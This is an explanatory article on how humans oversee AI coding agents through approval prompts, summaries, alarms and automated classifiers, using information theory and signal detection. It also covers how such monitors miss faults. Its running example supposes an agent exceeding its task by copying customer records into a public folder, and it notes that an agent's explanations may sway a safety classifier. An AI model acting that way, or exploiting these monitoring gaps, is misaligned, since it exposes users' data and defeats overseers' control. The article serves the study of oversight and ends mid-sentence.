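# Human oversight of AI systems through fast, low-bandwidth signals

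## What does it mean to oversee an AI system through a narrow channel?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person supervises the system and can stop or correct it when it goes wrong. In practice, that person often sees very little of what the system does. For example, a software developer might ask a coding agent to repair an online shop's checkout page. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own. The agent works for an hour, opening sixty files, changing eleven of them and running a few dozen commands. Meanwhile, the developer is answering mail. She sees only four approval prompts (each a request to allow or refuse a single action), a five-sentence summary, and a green check mark showing that the automated tests passed. She clicks "approve" four times, skims the summary and accepts the result. Whether she oversaw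 the agent depends on what could have gone wrong during that hour and whether she could have detected any of it from what she was shown.

### Two directions and three properties

The developer is the overseer here, the person who is supposed to notice the system's faults and who can stop or correct it. The signal is whatever reaches her about the agent's behaviour, such as text, a light, a sound or a vibration. The response is whatever she can send back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and the intervention changes what she monitors next. She relies on the signal to monitor and on the response to intervene.

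A channel can be wide in one direction and narrow in the other. A developer may see every changed line but only be able to accept or reject the change, or may hear only a beep but be free to type any instruction. The response channel can also be narrower in practice than it looks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Some had given up on correcting an agent in the middle of a task because it did not get back on track. One stopped the agent, rewrote the instruction and started again, so during the task that developer used the channel only to stop the agent, even though the text box accepted instructions of any length.

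The word "narrow" conflates three properties of a signal. Compression is how much of the system's behaviour the signal leaves out. Pace is how quickly the overseer must respond for the response to be useful. Form is whether the signal is text. The green check mark is about as compressed as a signal can be, since it distinguishes only "passed" from "failed", but it has no deadline. A live log of the agent's commands leaves out little, but it scrolls past at the agent's speed. A collision alarm in a car is compressed, urgent and wordless, which is probably why people picture narrow channels that way.

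Bandwidth is the number of bits of information a channel carries per second, so it depends on compression and pace but not on form. Distinguishing these three properties matters mostly for choosing a remedy. More time helps an overseer who cannot keep up with a log, but not one who sees only a check mark. Turning a written warning into a tone changes its form but may not add any information. Gaube and colleagues list other ways in which signals vary, including frequency, completeness and relevance. Relevance deserves more attention than it gets, because a small signal about what the overseer needs to know is more useful than a large one about something else.

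### Common arrangements

The usual ways of overseeing an agent differ on all of these properties.

| Arrangement | Signal | Compression | Pace | Form | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | One proposed action | Low for the action, high for its context | No timer, but work stands still | Text | Allow or refuse |
| Plan approval | The intended steps, before work begins | High: intentions only | The overseer's own | Text | Accept, reject or rewrite |
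| Live monitoring | Log of actions, or the agent's written reasoning | Low | The agent's | Mostly text | Interrupt, redirect or stop |
| Final review | Finished work, summary, test results | Anything from none to one bit | Usually the overseer's own | Text and icons | Accept, reject or ask for changes |
| Alarm | Notice that something crossed a threshold | Very high | Often seconds | Sound, light, touch or text | Stop, take over or ignore |

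"Human in the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person before it continues, as with per-action and plan approval. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in, as with live monitoring and alarms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human in the loop" more broadly, for any setup in which people actively take part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data.

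At final review, the developer can still refuse the new checkout code, but it is too late to refuse a command that ran forty minutes ago. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, treat code review and action approval as separate checks for this reason. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. If the agent copied customer records into a public folder to test the checkout page, the final list of changed lines would not show it.

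Evidence on live monitoring is mixed. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only scanned it quickly. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. A year later, 57% of respondents to a survey by Wu and colleagues said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The two findings may not conflict much, because the samples differ (12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft) and "watching the output" can mean a glance every ten minutes.

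Usage records give limited evidence of how closely people watch an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, draws on sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic infers that users shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That seems plausible, though only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that the user was watching, but not that they would have noticed a fault.

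People put more effort into approving plans. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) concentrated their supervision in the planning stage so that they would need less of it later. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. A plan is short, arrives before any damage is done, and covers choices the user has an opinion on. But it describes work that has not happened yet, and the agent can depart from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating the plan as an accurate account of what the agent went on to do.

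Coding agents have recently moved towards alarms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans have instead sent each action to an automated classifier, which allows or blocks it. Anthropic defends the change with tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or turns to the user, and three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the manual prompts. The user now gets far fewer signals, and each is more likely to matter. But the absence of an alarm now tells the user only that the classifier found nothing, so its value depends on how well the classifier detects dangerous actions.

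Developers set some controls before the agent starts, such as a list of forbidden commands or a sealed-off environment. These controls need no channel during the run, and they leave fewer faults that the signal has to reveal.

### Why full review is not the default

Agents produce too much, too quickly, for a person to read everything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one message from a user sets off around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and that the agent writes about 2,400 words per turn. Reading that takes ten minutes at an ordinary speed of some 240 words a minute, but the median turn in an earlier Anthropic study lasted about 45 seconds. The comparison is rough, since it sets an average beside a median from a different sample, but the gap is more than tenfold and a more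 careful comparison is unlikely to close it. The people best able to review the output also have more of it to read. In sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task, each message set off about 3,200 words, against 600 for novices.

Long unattended runs were rare at the start of 2026. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so the developer's unbroken hour was an extreme case at the time. That 45-minute threshold had nearly doubled in three months.

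Developers' accounts are consistent with the arithmetic. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% said that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading the code once is not enough, because an agent that fixes one defect may change other parts of the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to go through all the code again after each fix.

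Some people still review AI output in full. One of those interviewees read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that person to know exactly how the code worked. And 52% of Wu's respondents said that they carefully review most or all of the generated code, which seems at odds with the 69%. Both figures are self-reported, and nobody checked how carefully the 52% reviewed the code. The pressure against full review is clearer for actions than for code, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

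### What effective oversight requires

Most overseers will work from a reduced signal. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that some action available to her would really avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. She also needs fitting intentions, since a person who does not care about the risk will not reduce it. All four conditions are necessary, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

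Compression threatens epistemic access most directly. If the customer records went into a public folder and none of the developer's six items mentioned it, neither her diligence nor her authority could help. A fast pace also threatens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, because no one can use an override button that works for only a split second. A narrow response threatens causal power too. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it an error to take an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

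The threat to self-control develops more slowly. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer's intentions can also drift. The developer is both the overseer and the customer, so she wants the checkout page repaired, but every refusal delays the repair. Mitchell and colleagues see this double role as a persistent problem with agents, because users must pursue their own goal while checking how the agent pursues it.

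Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, undermines several of the conditions at once. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the developer might see a green check mark and never look at refunds, which no test covers. In a commission error, the overseer acts on automated advice that is wrong. For example, the developer might delete a database table because the summary calls it unused, when the shop's accounts depend on it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, where it is rational to focus on other things.

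Oversight through a narrow channel can still be effective. In another of their examples, a worker sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. The worker has only milliseconds to act and sends a single bit, but this counts as effective oversight because the relevant fact is in plain view. They also list preselecting cases for review as a way to improve epistemic access. An overseer who reads five well-chosen items may know more of what matters than one who is overwhelmed by five hundred.

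In their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a developer whose signal could not have revealed the fault is not responsible for missing it. She or her employer may well be responsible for choosing such a signal, though. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", so their account cannot settle whether a five-sentence summary is enough.

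### Counting what the overseer catches

Evaluating oversight through a narrow channel requires measuring three rates. The detection rate is the share of faults that the overseer or an automated check catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless cases wrongly flagged or rejected. The base rate is the share of all reviewed cases that contain faults.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. An overseer with a detection rate of 80% stops 8 of the 10. If her false-alarm rate is 5%, she also stops about 50 of the 990 harmless actions, so only about one refusal in seven is justified. If the base rate were 10%, nearly two refusals in three would be justified, and her colleagues would think her judgment had improved even though her detection and false-alarm rates were the same.

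Base rates also limit what can be learned from an approval rate. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve by reflex, but grants that most of the requests are probably harmless. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 97%. A person who refused 3% at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about 3% of the dangerous requests. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and nobody records that in ordinary use.

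## How much can a person take in and decide in a few seconds?

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one thing among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the game to make a first estimate of the speed of thought. A player who takes a few seconds to think of one of those million things produces 20 bits in that time, or at most 10 bits per second.

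Expected events carry less information than surprising ones. An event with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits and one with a 97% chance carries about 0.04.

### Choosing a response

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick sat people in front of up to ten lamps, with a key for each finger. When a lamp lit up, they pressed the matching key. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. A year later the American psychologist Ray Hyman varied how often each light came on and found that what mattered was the average information in the choice. The Hick–Hyman law puts this as

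*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

where *T* is the average reaction time, *a* is the time needed to see and move when there is nothing to choose, *H* is the average information in bits, and *b* is the extra time per bit. For *n* equally likely options, *H* is log<sub>2</sub>*n*. Otherwise it is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) over the options, weighted by how often each occurs.

Zheng and Meister put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes *b* 0.2 seconds. If *a* is also 0.2 seconds, choosing between two lamps takes 0.4 seconds and choosing among eight takes 0.8, so four times as many options take only twice as long.

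The time added per bit varies a lot between tasks. Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Human information processing in complex networks*, showed people a row of five squares 1,500 times and had them press the keys matching the highlighted ones. Each additional bit of surprise slowed responses by only 32 milliseconds and raised errors by only 0.3%. That slowdown is a sixth of the one Hick found, perhaps because the squares showed people directly which keys to press.

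An approval prompt offers two options, so choosing between them takes at most a fifth of a second. If the right answer is "allow" 97% of the time, the average information falls to 0.19 bits and the predicted time to 0.04 seconds. The Hick–Hyman law therefore gives no reason to expect approvals to be slow, but it covers only the choice of a response once the person knows what the signal calls for. People know this as soon as they see a lit lamp, whereas an overseer asked to approve deleting a folder must first work out what is in it and whether anyone needs it.

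### Where "ten bits per second" comes from

Zheng and Meister collected measurements from many other tasks. For each task, they count only the information in differences in behaviour that matter for it, then divide by the time. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second at five letters a word. Because English text is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained the figure as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to this count, because it does not change the text.

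Rates are also low when people only have to take in information, so slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes of study, a rate of 4.9 bits per second.

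Most of these rates come from champions. According to The New York Times (2024), the average person in the typing study behind the calculation typed 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the roughly 10 bits per second that a person acts on. They conclude that a faster connection to a computer would not help much, and predict that even someone with a brain implant would communicate at about the same rate of 10 bits per second.

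The main objection to the figure comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, where most of the nervous system's information flows (published comment, summarised in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei told the New York Times that counting the signals used to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Overseeing an agent is mostly a conscious task, so the objection matters less here than it does for neuroscience. It may matter for a driver who swerves by reflex.

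A second difficulty is that any figure in bits depends on what we assume the person already knows. For speech, one widely cited estimate across 17 languages is 39 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word in recorded English conversations was from the words before it, and got about 13 bits per second. Most of the gap comes from context, which makes words easier to predict. For example, "protein" is a rare word, but few listeners are surprised to hear it at the end of a sentence about the benefits of eating fish.

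| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| English conversation, allowing for context | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages, with little allowance for context | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

These rates come from Zheng and Meister's survey, except the conversation figure, which is Bergey and DeDeo's. The reading rate looks high because it assumes a fast reader. At one bit per letter, 28 to 45 bits per second is about 340 to 540 words a minute, whereas Xie and Alanwar give the ordinary speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second. "Ten" is best read as "between five and fifty", which is still tiny next to what an agent produces.

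### Ten seconds with a long trace

Suppose the step-by-step record of an agent's work, called its trace, is 10,000 words long. An overseer who reads 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read it all, and in ten seconds could read about 42 words, or 0.4% of it. If one sentence records that the agent copied customer data into a public folder, an overseer who reads 42 consecutive words from a random point has well under a 1% chance of finding it.

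Even skimming is too slow to cover the whole trace in a few seconds. Zheng and Meister cite speed readers who reach 700 words a minute but understand less of what they read. At that speed they would still need 14 minutes for the whole trace, and in ten seconds they would read just over 1% of it. Searching for a word is much quicker, but the overseer has to know which word to search for.

However, 42 words can be enough if they are well chosen. "The agent copied customer records into a folder that anyone on the internet can open" takes under four seconds to read. But a person or program must choose those words beforehand, and the overseer depends on that choice.

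### Trading accuracy for speed

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The most widely used account of it is the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978). In this model, a person choosing between two options gradually collects noisy evidence. Each piece moves a running total towards one option or the other, and the person responds when the total reaches either option's threshold. Low thresholds make decisions faster but less accurate, because noise can push the total to the wrong threshold before enough evidence has built up.

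In the simplest version, the total starts halfway between the two thresholds. The error rate is then 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>2*k*</sup>), where *k* is the height of the threshold relative to the quality of the evidence. For evidence of constant quality, the average decision time is proportional to *k* × tanh(*k*). At *k* = 1, the person errs 12% of the time. Halving the threshold from there cuts the decision time by 70% but raises the error rate to 27%, while doubling it makes decisions take two and a half times as long and lowers the error rate to 2%.

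In Ratcliff's model, the running total of evidence need not start midway between the two thresholds. Someone who expects to approve starts closer to the "approve" threshold, so they need less evidence to reach it, and this bias has more effect when they hurry. The model best fits simple decisions that take a second or two, and reviewing an agent's work is more complicated. It still shows that extra time improves accuracy only while new evidence keeps arriving, so looking longer at a bare check mark doesn't help.

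### AI advice under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how time pressure affects people who are given AI advice. Participants recruited online played doctors to sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules to work out the best medicine. One group saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. A third got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without AI help, and a fourth got no AI help. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

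The researchers created time pressure with two on-screen clocks, one for the session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out. Participants could still go over time. The main measure was overreliance, the share of cases in which a participant gave the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or inferior.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first sped up from 48 to 39 seconds per puzzle. Their overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, too small a change to rule out chance. But people who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single condition for 20 minutes. Here, time pressure clearly increased overreliance among those who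 saw the advice first. Under pressure, they also worked faster and overrelied on the AI more often than those who had to answer before seeing the advice.

Average accuracy barely showed these effects. In the first experiment, people who saw the advice first scored 0.74 without the clocks and 0.72 with them, on a scale where the best medicine counts as 1 and an inferior one as a half. Following the AI saves time and is usually right, so gains on easy cases can hide losses on cases where the AI is wrong. For someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, those losses matter most. An employer who tracked only average accuracy and time per case would probably conclude that the clocks were worth using.

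The result is limited because a puzzle took most of a minute, far longer than most people spend on an approval prompt, and because the overreliance measure also counts people who reached the AI's inferior answer on their own. People also differed a good deal. Those who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half, with or without the clocks.

Other studies have found mixed effects of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stayed less close to the AI's suggestion when they had more time, and work by Cao and colleagues in which pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts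 estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but when it did happen under pressure, the experts appeared to move further towards the wrong advice. Hurry therefore seems to make bad advice more harmful, but it is unclear by how much, and percentages from the alien medicine task should not be applied to software.

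### Taking back the wheel

Automated driving is the best-studied case of a person who must step in within seconds. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away from the road until the car signals her to take over. Researchers measure the takeover time from that signal to her first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals, nearly always in a simulator.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. They were quicker when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or tablet, or doing something else that kept their eyes off the road.

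Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control of an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive at 70 miles an hour on a simulated motorway, with and without something to read, and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to take over.

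Drivers who take over quickly can also make worse decisions. In *"Take over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers who were busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions, as the speed–accuracy trade-off predicts. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. A driver can have her hands on the wheel in under three seconds without yet properly understanding the traffic around her.

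An overseer of a software agent is in some ways worse off than these drivers. A driver who looks up sees the road and has years of practice in reading it. A developer who answers an alarm about an agent's forty-minute run has to reconstruct what the agent was doing before she can tell whether to stop it. Unlike a driver, though, she can often pause the agent while she thinks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

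Some decisions cannot wait, including those in air defence. The American Patriot system uses radar and a computer to track and classify approaching objects, then either recommends firing or fires automatically, depending on its mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so it appeared to be heading for the battery itself. The battery's crew had no working link to the wider network. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They fired, and both men aboard the aircraft died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had had about one minute to decide. Had they waited,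 the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

The crew had a minute, much longer than people needed to respond to Hick's lamps, and their response required only one bit. But they lacked evidence that the classification was wrong. The symbol on the screen and the missing reply both supported it, and thinking harder about either would not have revealed the error. The board also found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that it covered generic threats rather than how to spot false alarms.

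On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew received an order to ready the launchers. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge may not have realized that readying the launchers gave up their veto.

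The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot batteries. This gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. But crews also had reason to fire quickly. Ballistic missiles arrive within minutes, and Patriot batteries engaged all nine that threatened their areas. Doubting every classification would have spared the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through.

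### When a glance is enough

Some people judge well in a second or two. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the fast decisions of fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgments. The situation must contain regular cues to what is happening or what will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People often feel just as sure when neither condition holds, so their confidence does not show that a judgment can be trusted.

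Familiar patterns help because they leave less to take in. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters remember a board in chunks that novices lack, so a master can see a well-known defence where a beginner sees seven separate pieces. Zheng and Meister report that typists also rely on familiar patterns and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Experts use what they already know to fill in the rest, which works as long as the new case resembles the old ones. Their expertise does not seem to let them take in information any faster.

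In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans and colleagues (2013) showed breast X-rays to radiologists and cell samples to specialists in reading them, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The experts could tell normal images from abnormal ones better than chance, while untrained people could not. But the experts could not reliably say where the abnormality was. An expert's glance is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but not a sound basis for sending the patient home.

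The Patriot crews had practice without the right feedback, since their training had taught them little about false alarms. Developers who approve an agent's actions get useful feedback on some mistakes but not others. After several hundred approvals, a developer has learned which commands break the program, because the damage shows up within minutes. She has probably learned very little about which ones expose a password, because nothing visible happens when they do.

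## What can a one-bit signal tell an overseer?

A developer can read a red or green light in a fraction of a second, so human speed is hardly a limit. How much she learns depends on how reliably the colour indicates a fault. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. A program checks each action before it runs and shows red for 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The light turns red for 90 of these and for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 red lights mark a harmful action. The other 10 harmful actions go through under a green light. The colour still changes the odds a good deal. Before the developer sees the light, the chance that an action is harmful is one in 1,000. Red raises it to about one in 57, and green lowers it to about one in 9,500.

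### Information about the fault

Mutual information expresses this as a single number. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

In the example, *X* is whether the action is harmful and *Y* is the colour of the light. *H*(*X*) is the developer's uncertainty about harm before she looks at the light. As in the Hick–Hyman law, it is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) over the possibilities. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is her average remaining uncertainty after she has seen the colour.

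At a base rate of one in 1,000, *H*(*X*) is only 0.0114 bits, because "harmless" is nearly always the right guess. The uncertainty is 0.0015 bits after a green light and 0.1283 bits after a red one. The average, weighted by how often each colour appears, is 0.0080 bits. The light therefore carries 0.0034 bits of information about harm, or 30% of the initial uncertainty. A red light leaves the developer less certain than before, because she can no longer safely assume that the action is harmless.

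The colour is much harder to predict than harm is. It carries 0.29 bits per action, but nearly 99% of that has nothing to do with harm. A perfect light, red for every harmful action and no others, would be a better signal even though it would carry only 0.0114 bits, because all of that would be about harm. Longer text is not necessarily more informative about harm either. A 10,000-word log of file edits carries no information about whether a command exposed customer records if the log would have been the same either way.

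An overseer who can only allow or refuse an action never needs more than one bit to choose correctly, provided that the bit shows whether she should refuse. Suppose the developer would refuse an action only if it put customer records in a public folder. A light that shows whether the action does this is as useful for her decision as the whole trace. She would need more information to find the folder and make it private.

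### What no display can restore

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can do with a signal after it has dropped something. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Anything that a person or program derives from the light's colour alone, such as a chart, a tone or a judgment, cannot carry more information about harm than the colour does. Training can teach the developer to make full use of the colour, but not to pick out the 10 harmful actions among 94,915 identical green lights. She could get information beyond the colour by inspecting some of those actions, but if she inspected 1,000 at random, she would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the 10.

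Information is often lost before it reaches the final display. If a program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and turns the light red above 50, scores of 51 and 99 look the same to the developer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious loss in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models act as overseers, accepting or rejecting restaurant recommendations after reading customer reviews. In one condition, the reviews kept their text but lost the restaurant's name, as happens on a dashboard that gathers every complaint about prices in one panel. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections there, the models cited the missing link between review and restaurant. When the researchers restored the names, the models no longer gave this reason and wrongful rejections fell sharply, though some remained.

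The inequality concerns the best possible use of a signal, but real overseers may do better with less information. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse at catching dangerous actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations swayed it. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

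### Which rate matters most

The effect of a red light is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds of harm after red = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and the light multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. Changing one rate at a time gives the following results for 100,000 actions.

| Change to the example | Red lights | Share of red lights that are right | Harmful actions under green | Bits about harm, per action |
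|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,085 | 1.8% | 10 | 0.0034 |
| Detection rate of 99% | 5,094 | 1.9% | 1 | 0.0042 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% | 590 | 15% | 10 | 0.0063 |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 | 5,850 | 15% | 100 | 0.033 |
| Base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 5,009 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.0003 |

Better detection barely changes how likely a red light is to be right, because the detection rate is already 90%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value helps as much as making harm ten times as common. The base rate has a larger effect on the number of bits the signal carries, because there is more to find out when harm is common. Designers usually can't change the base rate, but they can use it to work out how low the false-alarm rate must be. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.09% for half of the red lights to be right.

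Serious faults may be rarer than one in 1,000. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and the rate per action is lower still because a run usually contains many actions. The monitor may have missed some faults, however, so the alerts don't give an exact count.

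Designers can raise the base rate of dangerous actions among those they check by exempting the actions least likely to do damage. Claude Code allows file reading and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. All other actions go through a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt, and a second stage reasons at length about the ones it flags. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

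If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one flag in 92 would be correct after the first stage and one in six after both. The information about harm would nearly double, from 0.0030 to 0.0058 bits, even though the two stages together would miss more than twice as many harmful actions as the first alone. The second stage can add information because it rereads the conversation and commands, which it could not do if it saw only the filter's "yes". The 17% miss rate for the full system comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

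### Discriminability and the threshold

Mutual information doesn't reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Whether the second stage is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous action than to block a harmless one. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, addresses this by separately measuring how well an observer can distinguish two kinds of case and how readily the observer says "yes".

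Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, sets out the standard model. Each case gives the observer a certain strength of evidence, which varies at random. Harmful cases produce stronger evidence on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. To estimate it from observed rates, researchers use

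d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the red light, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Anthropic's quick filter also has a d′ of about 2.9. By this measure it is no better or worse than the imaginary light, and its lower threshold explains why it catches slightly more and raises more false alarms. With the second stage added, d′ rises to about 3.6, so the full system really does tell dangerous actions from harmless ones better, besides being slower to block.

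Landy also derives the best place for the threshold. Measured in standard deviations above the average harmless case, it is

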